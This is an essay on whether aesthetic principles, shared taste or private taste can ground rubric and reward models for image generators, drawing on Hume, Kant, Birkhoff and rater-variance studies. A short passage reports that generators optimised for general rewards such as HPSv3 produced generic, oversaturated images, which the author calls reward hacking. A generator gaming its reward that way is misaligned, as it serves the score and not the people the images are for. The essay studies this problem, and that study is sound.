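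Walton sides with the group that finds *Guernica* violent and dynamic, because Picasso intended it as a painting and painting was an established category in his society. This reasoning works less well for things that nobody made. A large Shetland pony looks lumbering for a Shetland but charming for a horse, and Malcolm Budd and Robert Stecker point out that both categories are correct. Generated images can be in a similar position. If the prompt asks for "a woodcut of three lemons", the judge model can use that category and not penalise the lack of soft shading. If it asks only for three lemons, the same flat shapes may be a crisp graphic design or a failed oil painting, and perhaps nobody intended either.

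Some rubric designs partly resemble Davies's principles. RubricRL, by Feng and colleagues, has separate criteria for each prompt, which could include "a dark background" for a Dutch still life and "flat, bright colours" for a nursery poster. Neither criterion applies to pictures in general. But Davies's types contain many existing works from which a critic could have learned what succeeds. Nobody has a comparable stock of examples for a cathedral made of soup, so whoever writes the criteria for that prompt has to take them from other kinds of picture.

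Criteria with learned weights, like those that Kao and colleagues fit to people's choices, are closer to Bender's tendencies. The weighted total replaces the single score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the item "the background is uncluttered" has a weight of 0.5, and two images differ only on this item. The formula then gives the uncluttered image a 62% chance of being chosen, so a few cases of people choosing the cluttered one do not refute it.

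When the developer uses the same weights as a reward, every uncluttered image receives the extra 0.5, even a picture of a street market that needed clutter. The developer fitted the item as a tendency, but adding it to every score makes it a rule without exceptions. One remedy is to let the weights depend on the prompt, as Kan and colleagues do. This combines Bender's approach with Davies's. An uncluttered background could then count for a lot in a product photograph and for nothing in a market scene.

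### What a principle can add to the judgments behind it

Both repairs still face the priority objection from the Stanford entry, that a principle drawn from works already judged good can be no sounder than those judgments. The objection is convincing about the judgments as a whole, but a principle can be better founded than any one of them. Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume compares general principles of art to the key. If a bad critic sees nothing wrong with a poem, another critic can show him a principle whose effect he feels in clearer examples, then show that it applies to this poem too. The bad critic then has reason to think that his taste has missed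 something. A principle drawn from people's judgments can therefore correct a judgment in a case where the relevant quality is faint or mixed with others.

The same thing happens with ordinary errors. If each of 25 raters picks the better of two pictures 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks the better one about 98% of the time. A rule fitted to thousands of judgments can benefit in a similar way, even if only one person looked at each pair, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. The rule may then be more reliable than a single rater at predicting which of two new pictures most people will prefer. Errors that the raters share don't cancel. If nearly all of them choose too quickly and are misled by glossy surfaces, the rule will favour gloss too, and collecting more judgments of the same kind will make the developer more confident in the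 rule without correcting it.

A developer needs a principle that remains accurate for pictures nobody has judged yet, but the principle does not have to prove a picture's merit to someone who dislikes it. Its accuracy on new pictures depends at least as much on the range of the original examples as on their number. Hume relied on works, such as Homer's, that had pleased readers in different countries for centuries, so a rule drawn from them is less likely to depend on one period's fashion. A set of preference pairs may come from a handful of generators and a single year. A rule drawn from them could be accurate for those generators' pictures but fail for the next generator's, especially once that generator has been trained to score highly under the rule.

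The calculation with 25 raters also assumes, like the Bradley-Terry formula, that differences in taste are noise. If a third of the raters simply like crowded pictures, the majority outvotes them without correcting any error.

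## The view that tastes differ too much for one standard

When a third of viewers like crowded pictures and the rest like sparse ones, there may be no fact beyond those preferences that makes either kind better. On the third view, calling a picture good only means that particular people or groups like it. A rubric could then correctly describe the taste of one person or group, but there would be no general quality for it to describe.

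Hume sets out the argument for this view before he replies to it. An opinion about a matter of fact can be wrong because it refers to something outside the person who holds it, but a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself. So if a thousand people respond differently to the same picture, none of them is mistaken. Looking for the picture's real beauty is then as pointless as asking whether a food is really sweet or bitter when it tastes different to different people.

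### Hume's qualified critics

Hume replies that nobody applies this principle consistently. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. (His other example, that Addison is far above Bunyan, is one that few critics would now call obvious.) Some people are therefore better judges than others, and he takes the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of the best ones. They need five qualifications:

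- good sense, to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose;
- delicacy, to notice small ingredients in a mixture;
- practice, which includes looking at the same work more than once, because showy beauty pleases at first and soon palls;
- comparison, since someone who has seen only coarse daubs will admire them;
- freedom from prejudice, which includes taking up the point of view of the audience the work was made for.

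Hume's account isn't circular as long as we can recognise good critics without first deciding which works are good. He says that whether someone has these qualifications is a question of fact, and some of them can indeed be checked this way. His account can also be tested. If the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, and people disagree mostly because they lack delicacy or practice, then experienced viewers should agree with one another more than beginners do.

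Hume accepts that people can disagree about taste without anyone being at fault, because they differ in temperament and age or in the customs of their time and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. The joint verdict of good critics can therefore place Milton above Ogilby but can't rank Ovid and Horace. As generators improve, more of the comparisons made in training will be like the one between Ovid and Horace.

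### Kant on the agreeable and the beautiful

Kant agrees with the sceptic about what he calls the agreeable. Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*, and it would be foolish to argue over whether wind instruments sound better than strings. But Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to say that a building or a poem is beautiful *for me*, because to call something beautiful is to claim that everyone ought to agree. He thinks people are entitled to make this claim when their pleasure doesn't depend on any private interest and comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, faculties that all human beings share.

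The claim is a demand for agreement, not a prediction of it, so a survey of how many people like the building could neither prove nor refute it. This protects Kant's position from the data below, but it also means that a developer can't find out what is beautiful by counting votes. Preference pairs record what people like, and several of the studies below asked about liking or attractiveness. A Kantian could say that both measure variation in the agreeable, which Kant never denied. That reply is harder to make about the studies that asked for ratings of beauty or aesthetic quality, although people may have reported only their own pleasure.

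### Taste as personal and social history

*Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a current version of the idea that people acquire their tastes from those around them. Celine Nguyen describes admiring, and later falling in love with, a woman who knew when to skip the newest Michelin-starred restaurant for an obscure local diner. Nguyen then joined a technology start-up where the chief executive encouraged the staff to watch French New Wave films and colleagues trusted the senior designers for their taste as much as for their work ethic. She came to see that good taste made people like and trust you more.

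Nguyen finds the same thing on a national scale in Victorian Britain. In 1835 the politician William Ewart argued in Parliament that Britain had to spread knowledge of art and design for its manufacturers to compete with the French. A parliamentary committee followed, and its report led to publicly funded design schools and to museums such as the V&A. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu concluded, more harshly, that what a society treats as legitimate taste is merely the taste of its ruling class.

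A history of how people acquired their tastes doesn't show that all tastes are equally good, since people also learn arithmetic at school and its answers can still be right or wrong. Ewart thought that French taste really was better. But if taste depends on upbringing and company, people with a common history should agree more with one another than with outsiders, and what they agree on should change over time. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024), a study of twins, offers some support. It examined how closely each person's ratings matched the average and found that, for abstract images, differences between people on this measure appeared to come entirely from environment, including the environment that twins share.

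### Measuring private taste

Disagreement in a set of ratings can come from lasting differences in taste, from some people rating everything harshly, or from people answering carelessly. To separate these, researchers have each person rate the same items twice and treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + person + person × item + error.

The item term is high for a picture that people generally like, and the person term is high for someone who rates everything generously. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally generous overall, but Anna gives a crowded still life a 6 and Ben gives it a 2. If they give the same ratings a week later, the difference goes into the person-by-item term, which represents private taste. If Anna's 6 becomes a 2, the change goes into the error term. Private taste can't be separated from a passing mood if each person rates each picture only once.

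Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, used the variances of these terms to calculate how much of taste is private:

private share = V(person × item) / (V(person × item) + V(item)).

In three experiments on the attractiveness of faces, he found that private taste was about as strong as shared taste. A second version of the index also counts the person term as private taste, on the assumption that generous raters really like more things.

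Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 male faces for attractiveness, both from 1 to 7. They saw each picture for five seconds, after a quick preview of the whole set, and repeated the procedure a week later. About half were told to follow their own taste, and this group's ratings varied as follows.

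| Source of variation | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Person × item (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Person | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Session effects | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.480 |

The private share of taste is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74 for the artworks and 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36 for the faces. The second version of the index gives 0.79 and 0.44. These shares leave out error. Private taste makes up a little under half of all the variation in the artwork ratings.

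The other women had to rate each picture as they thought people in general would. This lowered the private share to 0.68 for artworks and 0.27 for faces. For faces the shared component grew, so the women apparently had some idea of a common standard. For artworks the shared component stayed at 0.453, while the error rose to 0.789. A developer who tells raters to ignore their own taste may therefore get less consistent answers about art that are no closer to a common standard.

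The index also depends on the pictures. If they are all about equally good, people have little to agree about, and the private share goes up. Leder and colleagues guarded against this by choosing artworks that a pilot group had liked to very different degrees. They could not calculate whether the difference between artworks and faces was statistically significant, but their result for faces closely matches Hönekopp's earlier figure of 0.37 for women judging men.

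### Which tastes people share

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* that people agreed a good deal about pictures of faces and natural landscapes, and much less about pictures of artworks, building interiors and building exteriors. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed more about the landscapes, although each person's own ratings were equally consistent for both.

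A later paper, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, puts the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's at 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Even the correlation for artworks is positive, so the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics went too far when it wrote in its announcement, *Beautiful nature* (2018), that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, while people bring their own experiences to buildings and art.

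Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, found an even higher private share for liking abstract art, 0.86 among 100 students and 0.85 in a repeat with 50 more people. The study used only three fairly similar artworks, which tends to raise the figure. Half of the first group studied art history, which allows a rough test of Hume's prediction. The private share for liking was 0.81 among the art history students and 0.91 among the others, a difference in the direction Hume would expect. But on other questions, such as how active or passive a picture looked, the art history students agreed with each other less than the others did. Students fall some way short of Hume's ideal critics, so this is weak evidence against him.

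The students also rated how the artworks looked to them. The private share was only 0.34 for whether a picture was warm or cold, and it was also below half for happy or sad and for heavy or light. It was above half for most of the other descriptions, including smooth or rough and aggressive or peaceful. People can thus largely agree that a picture is warm and still disagree about whether they like it. If that holds more widely, some rubric items could have a common standard even though no single set of weights suited everyone.

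There is less evidence across cultures. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* (2016) found that Chinese and Western viewers responded differently to the perspective used in traditional Chinese and Western paintings, but that both groups preferred landscapes to pictures of people. It compares the groups and doesn't give a private share for either. The students in Vienna had similar ages and educations, so a more varied sample would probably agree less. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024) also reports high private shares for voices, between 0.59 and 0.75 depending on the style of singing or speech.

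### A reliable average that fits few people

The averaged artwork ratings in the study by Leder and colleagues had a reliability of 0.92, which suggests that another group of the same size and kind would rank the artworks in nearly the same order. Yet the ratings of any two women had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Both figures can be right, because averaging cancels private tastes and keeps whatever people share. For n raters with an average correlation of r, the reliability of their average is

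n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

With 47 raters and a correlation of r = 0.2 between any two of them, the reliability of their average rating is 9.4 / 10.2 = 0.92. Hönekopp complained that researchers on facial attractiveness had mistaken this kind of reliability for agreement between people. For beauty ratings of a standard set of photographs, *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019) similarly reports a reliability of 0.976 for the averages but a typical correlation of 0.40 between two people.

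A scalar reward model trained on many people's choices estimates such an average, and so does a rubric with weights fitted to them. Suppose that a reward measured the average perfectly. Its correlation with one typical person's ratings would be the square root of r, or about 0.45 for the abstract artworks. If ratings follow a normal distribution, two rankings with a correlation of ρ put a random pair of pictures in the same order with probability

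1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

which is about 65% here. The perfect reward would therefore be wrong about a third of this person's preferences. Collecting more ratings hardly helps. Going from 47 raters to 4,700 raises the reliability from 0.92 to 0.999, but the share of one person's preferences that the average gets right goes only from 64% to 65%. By contrast, a reward that knew her own stable taste perfectly could reach about 82%, given that her ratings in the two sessions correlated at about 0.71. The rest is her own inconsistency.

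A single reward would serve some people better than others. *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience* found that people's tastes in everyday scenes and sounds differed mainly in how close they were to the average. A generator trained on average preferences may satisfy people with typical taste but offer little to those with unusual taste, and the average score will not show the difference.

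### Rewards fitted to one person

One response is to use the same features for everyone but weight them differently for each user. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, had a model label 50,000 images with about 500 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood, and compressed these into 50 dimensions. They fitted each user's weights to that user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each user's weights are a shared set plus a personal adjustment, which stays small for a user who has made few choices.

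They tested this on 631 people who had compared generated images on a public website. The reward predicted about 77% of held-out choices with personal weights, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights could not have improved the predictions if differences between users were only noise. But the 50 dimensions are unnamed and nobody wrote them as criteria, so the result supports personal weights more than it supports rubrics.

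Bai and colleagues also used the personal rewards to steer an image generator, and its images won 63% of comparisons with ordinary ones. GPT-5.5 judged those comparisons using a profile of each user's past choices, and the users themselves never saw the images.

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected 70,000 ratings of the aesthetic quality of about 5,000 generated images and trained a model to predict individual users' ratings. For a new user who had rated 15 images, the model put 66.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user. Different people ranked some pairs in opposite orders, and a single score can do no better than 50% on these. The model ordered them correctly 61.4% of the time for users it had been trained on and 55.2% of the time for new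 users.

They then had a language model rewrite prompts to raise the predicted rating for each of six users, and showed people the resulting images without saying how they were made. From 7,650 comparisons they calculated scores like those of chess players:

| How the image was made | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 |
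| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised for Q-Align, another general reward | 922 |

On the Elo scale used in chess, a 27-point lead means people would choose the image made for their own taste over one made for somebody else's about 54% of the time, which is a real but small gain. Images made for somebody else's taste also did better than unoptimised ones, so the model had learned some preferences people share. The low scores of the two general rewards therefore can't be due only to averaging over tastes. Maerten and colleagues describe the images those rewards produced as generic and oversaturated, which looks more like reward hacking.

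Each user can also have a different rubric. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) trained a model to explain a user's past choices in words, derive criteria from the explanations, and score new images on them. On the researchers' own test, it predicted 85% of choices, compared with 68% for the best model without the user's history. That test covered only 75 users, and the researchers had removed sets of images that people seemed unlikely to disagree about. On the larger public collection that Bai and colleagues also drew on, the scores were 64% and 60%, and an untrained model given the user's history reached 61.5%.

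These methods require personal data and computation. Most users in Bai and colleagues' study had supplied more than 60 choices for fitting the weights, and each new image takes 30 rounds of adjustment, each requiring a full run of the generator. The method of Maerten and colleagues can require 100 trial images for one request, and their model also uses information such as age, gender and nationality. A record of someone's choices may reveal things they would rather keep private. It also describes their taste at the time they made those choices. A reward fitted to Nguyen's choices at 21 would not have reflected what she soon learned from her partner.

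### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations about several matters of fact.

- **Do measurable features predict liking?** Generalists expect some features to predict it even for new pictures. On Sibley's account, neutral features should be much better at ruling qualities out than at establishing them. If tastes differ too much for one standard, features may predict one person's liking well and a crowd's poorly.
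- **Can people say what they are responding to?** Beardsley drew his criteria from critics' reasons, so he needs those reasons to be roughly accurate. Isenberg doesn't, because he thinks the reasons only direct attention. Panels of experts who rate creativity offer a way to look for agreement without stated reasons.
- **Do written criteria predict which image people choose?** A generalist expects them to, at least within one kind of work. On the third view they should do clearly better with weights, or whole lists, fitted to each person.
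- **Do the criteria still work after training?** Sibley warned that a slight change in an object can ruin the calculations of someone who goes by rules alone, and training makes a great many changes. A generalist who has found the right principles should expect them to hold up better.
- **Does training on criteria make pictures look alike?** It need not if there are many ways to be balanced, as Kulka's three paintings suggest. If the criteria describe an average taste, training is likely to favour a few safe styles.

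## Whether measurable features predict what people like

In the 1870s the German psychologist Gustav Fechner began to study beauty by showing people simple shapes and recording which they preferred. Psychologists have since tried to predict liking from features ranging from a rectangle's proportions to the thousands of numbers a neural network computes from a photograph. If generalists are right, at least some of these features should predict liking for pictures nobody has rated.

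### Fechner's rectangles

Fechner was testing a "universal law" that another German psychologist, Adolf Zeising, had announced some years earlier. Zeising thought the key to beauty in nature and art was the golden section, which divides a line so that the shorter part is to the longer part as the longer part is to the whole, a ratio of about 0.618. *The golden ratio* recounts that Fechner made ten rectangles with different proportions and asked many observers to pick the best and the worst. They most often chose the rectangle with a ratio of 0.62 as the best.

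Later results differ from Fechner's and from one another. *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness* points out that some studies report the average choice and others the most common one. If half of a group picked a ratio of 0.44 and the other half picked 0.80, the average would be 0.62, although nobody had chosen it. Averaging can't explain Fechner's own result, which was the most common choice. But in two new experiments, people showed no significant preference for the golden ratio in geometric figures, the kind of object Fechner had used. They slightly preferred it in photographs of people and, in only one of the experiments, in sculptures and paintings.

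*Individual preferences for certain types of spirals* notes that, besides proportions, Fechner expected associations to have a strong influence on what people like. For example, someone may like a rectangle because it reminds them of a postcard, which measuring its sides wouldn't show.

### Birkhoff's formula and its rival

In 1933 the American mathematician George Birkhoff put Hutcheson's "uniformity amidst variety" into numbers. He thought that looking at an object takes effort, which increases with its complexity, and that order rewards the effort. His aesthetic measure is therefore

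M = O / C,

where O is order and C is complexity. He defined both separately for each class of object, and Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, sets out his rules for polygons.

Birkhoff defines a polygon's complexity as the number of straight lines needed to contain all its edges. A square needs four, and a six-pointed star needs six because its twelve edges lie in pairs on the same lines. Order is a sum of points, with 1 for symmetry about a vertical axis and up to 1 for visual balance. The square also gets 2 points for rotation and the star gets 3, which is half the number of positions in a full turn at which each looks the same. A polygon gets 2 more if all its edges fit a grid of horizontal and vertical lines, or 1 if they fit certain slanting grids. Birkhoff subtracts up to 2 for faults such as very sharp angles.

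| | Upright square | Six-pointed star |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical symmetry | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | 2 | 3 |
| Fit to a grid | 2 | 1 |
| Faults | 0 | 0 |
| **Order (O)** | **6** | **6** |
| **Complexity (C)** | **4** | **6** |
| **O / C** | **1.5** | **1** |
| **O × C** | **24** | **36** |

No polygon scores higher than the upright square under Birkhoff's formula. Birkhoff noticed this and warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far". Every ordinary rectangle scores 1.25 under the same rules, whatever its proportions, so the formula could not reproduce Fechner's result even if that result were sound.

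Birkhoff checked his scores mainly against his own sense of beauty, according to *On the beauty of vases*. Douchová reports that when psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s asked volunteers which shapes they preferred, the answers did not correlate with the formula's scores. One defence is that Birkhoff wanted to measure only the formal side of beauty, without personal associations, while the volunteers said what they liked. But then it is unclear what observation could confirm the formula, and it would not help a developer who wants people to like the results.

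The British psychologist Hans Eysenck also compared Birkhoff's scores with people's ratings. According to *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*, he found that complexity and order both made shapes more attractive. His alternative is usually written M = O × C, although Douchová credits the multiplied form to the French information theorist Abraham Moles. The square and the star have the same order, so Birkhoff's formula ranks the square higher because it is simpler, while the product ranks the star higher because it is more complex. Hutcheson and Beardsley would agree with the product's ranking, since both held that more variety is better if unity stays the same. But the product has the odd consequence that a shape can never be too complex as long as its order doesn't fall.

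### Complexity and the average curve

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that measurable features such as novelty and complexity predict what people like. On his account, novel and complex things raise a person's arousal, and people find moderate arousal the most pleasant. Liking should therefore rise with complexity up to a point and then fall, in an upside-down U.

Some experiments have found this curve. *Gaussian Curvature Entropy for Curved Surface Shape Generation* describes one by Harry Munsinger and colleagues in which people preferred shapes with a moderate number of corners. But *Examining Complexity across Domains* lists many others, on pictures and on music, in which liking rose or fell steadily with complexity or had no clear relation to it. *Berlyne Revisited* defends part of the theory, noting that people usually find complex works more arousing, even in studies that didn't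 find the curve. But a reward based on the theory would have to predict liking from arousal, and the evidence for that link is much less consistent.

The studies also measure complexity in different ways, such as counting elements, edge density or the size of the compressed image file. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies, 2023) cites correlations of 0.60 to 0.82 between such measures. At a correlation of 0.60, two measures share only 36% of their variance, so two studies of complexity can disagree because they measured different things.

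Even when average ratings follow Berlyne's curve, few individuals may follow it. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, had 30 people rate 144 grey computer-made patterns of circles, hexagons, squares and triangles. The average ratings formed the curve. An algorithm then grouped the participants by how their ratings varied. Average liking fell as complexity increased in a group of 20 (a correlation of −0.79) and rose in the other group of 10 (0.87). *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* splits the curve for music in the same way.

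Two opposite straight lines would average to another straight line, so the hump must come from bends in the groups' curves. Suppose the 20 people rate simple, medium and complex patterns 6, 5.5 and 3, and the 10 people rate them 3, 5.5 and 6. The averages are then 5, 5.5 and 4, so medium patterns score highest although they are nobody's favourite. A rubric item that asks for moderate complexity would agree perfectly with these averages, and a generator trained on it would give all 30 people their second choice.

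It is less certain that people fall into two groups than that they disagree. Güçlütürk and colleagues compared ways of dividing people into two to eight groups, but the method can't test for a single group, so it would have divided them even if their preferences were spread evenly between the extremes.

### Adding up many features

A single feature rarely predicts much about what people like. *On the role of color in the aesthetic appreciation of paintings* examined about 74,000 paintings from three collections and found that the best-liked paintings in each had more varied colours than the least-liked. But among the abstract paintings in one collection, the correlation between colour variety and liking was 0.27, so colour variety accounted for only about 7% of the variance in liking. A natural next step is to combine many weak features.

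In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (2020; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2021), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues predicted how much people would like a painting from a weighted sum of its features, the same arithmetic that a simple rubric uses. Online, 1,359 people rated about 60 paintings each, and seven people in the laboratory rated all 1,001. From a longer list of features, a statistical procedure kept the 13 that best predicted liking. A computer measured nine of them, such as contrast in hue, blur and the size of the largest region. Thirteen people with experience of art judged the other four, which were how concrete, dynamic, warm and emotionally positive each painting was.

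The weighted sum predicted people's ratings better than chance, even with weights fitted entirely to other people's ratings. Iigaya and colleagues also tested 716 photographs, rated by 382 new people, using only the computer-measured features. Weights learned from paintings predicted ratings of photographs, and vice versa. This is good evidence for tendencies of the kind Bender described, but weaker evidence that they are strong, because with so much data even a weak correlation can beat chance. For someone who rated 1,001 paintings, a correlation of about 0.1 would pass the test Iigaya and colleagues used, but it would explain only 1% of the variance.

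The best weights also differed between people. Most of the online participants (78%) apparently preferred scenery and impressionism, while 15% preferred abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% strongly preferred dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. John O'Doherty, who led the research, says in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the method did not explain part of each person's taste, which may depend on what a painting means to them and on their past experience.

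The computer-measured features could predict, better than chance, whether the experienced judges had found a painting more dynamic than most. "Dynamic" is on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms, so neutral features carry some information about when an aesthetic term applies. Sibley could accept this, since he granted that a man without taste might often guess right, and predicting better than chance falls far short of having a rule for applying the term.

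Predictions improve when the features are closer to an overall verdict. Sidhu, McDougall and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings*, collected ratings of 480 paintings from 598 people. They compared 11 features that a computer can measure, including brightness, symmetry and edge density, with four that people have to judge, such as how meaningful a painting seems. The human judgments predicted beauty and liking much better. Similarly, *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) found that average ratings depended more on whether people liked the content of an image and would share it than on composition, light or colour. But liking an image's content and being willing to share it are already close to liking the image. The rubric item "the content is appealing" would probably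 predict choices well for the same reason, but it specifies very little.

### Features that nobody can name

A neural network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a long list of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything critics have a name for. Researchers can use these numbers instead of features such as symmetry or brightness to predict how much people like an image. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,048 such numbers with the 11 measured features, using five people's ratings of 477 of the paintings from Sidhu and colleagues' study. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings for paintings not used to train the models.

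| | Average rating, 11 features | Average rating, network | Single rater, 11 features | Single rater, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Abstract, liking | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Representational, beauty | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Representational, liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The network raised the share of variance explained in the average beauty ratings of abstract paintings from 9% to 39%. It made almost no difference to the share explained in liking ratings of the same paintings (27.5% against 27.7%). Some of the gains may come from the choice of model rather than the features, because Bethi and colleagues put the 11 features into a simple weighted sum and the network's numbers into a more flexible model.

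The correlations for single raters are much lower, and even the highest explains only about 16% of the variance. Each single-rater model learned from just 140 paintings. It is also unclear whether each "rater" was one person, since the original study had 598 participants.

Bartho and colleagues found that 20 statistical properties of images, such as measures of colour and of changes in brightness, predicted ratings about as accurately as the unnamed features of an object-recognition network. They used 500 images from each of twelve collections of paintings, photographs and computer-generated pictures. The accuracy of both methods varied a great deal from one collection to another. The properties that predicted ratings were similar within paintings and within photographs but differed between the two. This fits Davies's principles for particular kinds of work better than it fits one list for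 all pictures.

Newer networks do better, at least on photographs. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) predicted the average beauty ratings of 900 photographs, each rated by at least 100 people. None of the networks had been trained to judge beauty, and the researchers fitted only a weighted sum of the numbers each network computed for a photograph. Networks trained on images alone explained up to 75% of the variance that any model could explain, and networks trained to match images with captions explained up to 87%.

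Conwell and colleagues then had a program write a caption for each photograph and predicted beauty from the caption alone. The first captions explained 39%, and better captions with a better language model explained 60%. They take this as support for the idea that much of what makes an image beautiful is hard to put into words. However, the captions only described what was in the photographs, and the program was not asked to describe what was beautiful about them. The rise from 39% to 60% also shows how much the result depends on how the photographs are described.

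The photographs were an easy test in one respect. The people who assembled the set chose them to provoke a wide range of good and bad feelings, so a network can do well by separating pleasant subjects from unpleasant ones. A training reward has to rank several images of the same subject, made for the same prompt, and doing well on the photographs doesn't guarantee that a network can do this.

A feature that has no name may still be possible to describe in words. Iigaya and colleagues trained the last layers of a network to predict average liking without giving it their list of features, yet they could recover the listed features from the network's internal activity. That activity may partly encode features that people can name, along with others that nobody had thought to list. A judge model that applies the rubric item "the composition is balanced" can draw on all of these features, while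 a fixed limit on differences in brightness leaves out nearly all of them.

### From the average viewer to one person

A model that explains 87% of the variance in average ratings explains far less of the variance in any one person's ratings. Two people's ratings of these photographs typically correlate at 0.40, so even a perfect model of the average would explain only about 40% of the variance in one person's ratings. If the model's errors are unrelated to that person's own taste, it explains 0.87 × 0.40, or about 35%. Better features could raise this to about 40%, but any further improvement would require information about the person.

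Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, measured how much predictions of people's ratings improve when they account for individual differences. He used ratings of 11,723 artworks by 553 people and placed each artwork on eight dimensions that were the same for everyone. Predictions that used one set of weights for all raters correlated at 0.43 with a person's ratings. Using 100 of each person's ratings to estimate how strongly they responded to each dimension raised the correlation to 0.55. Also allowing a person's preferences to run in the opposite direction from most people's raised it to 0.58. The three sets of predictions explained roughly 19%, 31% and 33% of the variance in a person's ratings.

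Raters differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art, and 28% preferred abstract art. The preferences formed a distribution with a single peak that extended past zero, so the 28% were part of one continuous range rather than a separate group. The groups that Güçlütürk and colleagues found may likewise be two ends of one range. A rubric that described the taste of the 28% would have to subtract points for "shows recognisable objects" rather than just give it less weight.

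The proportion of people who prefer the opposite of what the majority likes varies between groups of raters. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the artworks used with the first group, very few had such preferences, and personal weights raised the correlation by only 0.03, compared with 0.12 in the first group. The groups differed in culture, age, recruitment method and rating scale, and Higashi could not tell which difference was responsible. A developer who finds that one set of weights suits a pool of raters therefore can't assume that it will suit the people who use the generator.

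*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* found a similar contrast between kinds of image. Viewers continuously rated the beauty of two films, the documentary *Home* and *Loving Vincent*, which consists of oil paintings. Visual features predicted these ratings from moment to moment, and models trained on one film or one group of viewers also predicted ratings for the other. The models generalized less well between viewers of *Loving Vincent* than between viewers of *Home*.

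People's inconsistency limits how accurately any system can predict their ratings. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) reports that individuals' ratings changed over time by more than an AI system's prediction error. The system used both image features and an earlier interview in which a language model asked each person about their taste.

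## Whether people can say what they are responding to

Anyone who writes a rubric has to say what makes a picture good, usually by thinking about why they like some pictures more than others. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments, and explain them with reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. If they are right, even a sincere and careful person could write a rubric whose criteria don't match what they respond to in a picture.

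### An experiment with posters

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues later tested what happens to people's taste when they try to explain it, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). They showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two reproduced paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous (a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions). About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after being told they wouldn't have to hand in their answers. The rest wrote about their degree subject and career plans. All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9, and each chose one to take home as an unexpected gift while alone in the room.

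| Poster | Rating, controls | Rating, reason-givers | Chosen by controls | Chosen by reason-givers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.5 | 6.6 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.6 | 5.5 | 33% | 23% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.9 | 6.2 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.0 | 5.4 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5% | 9% |

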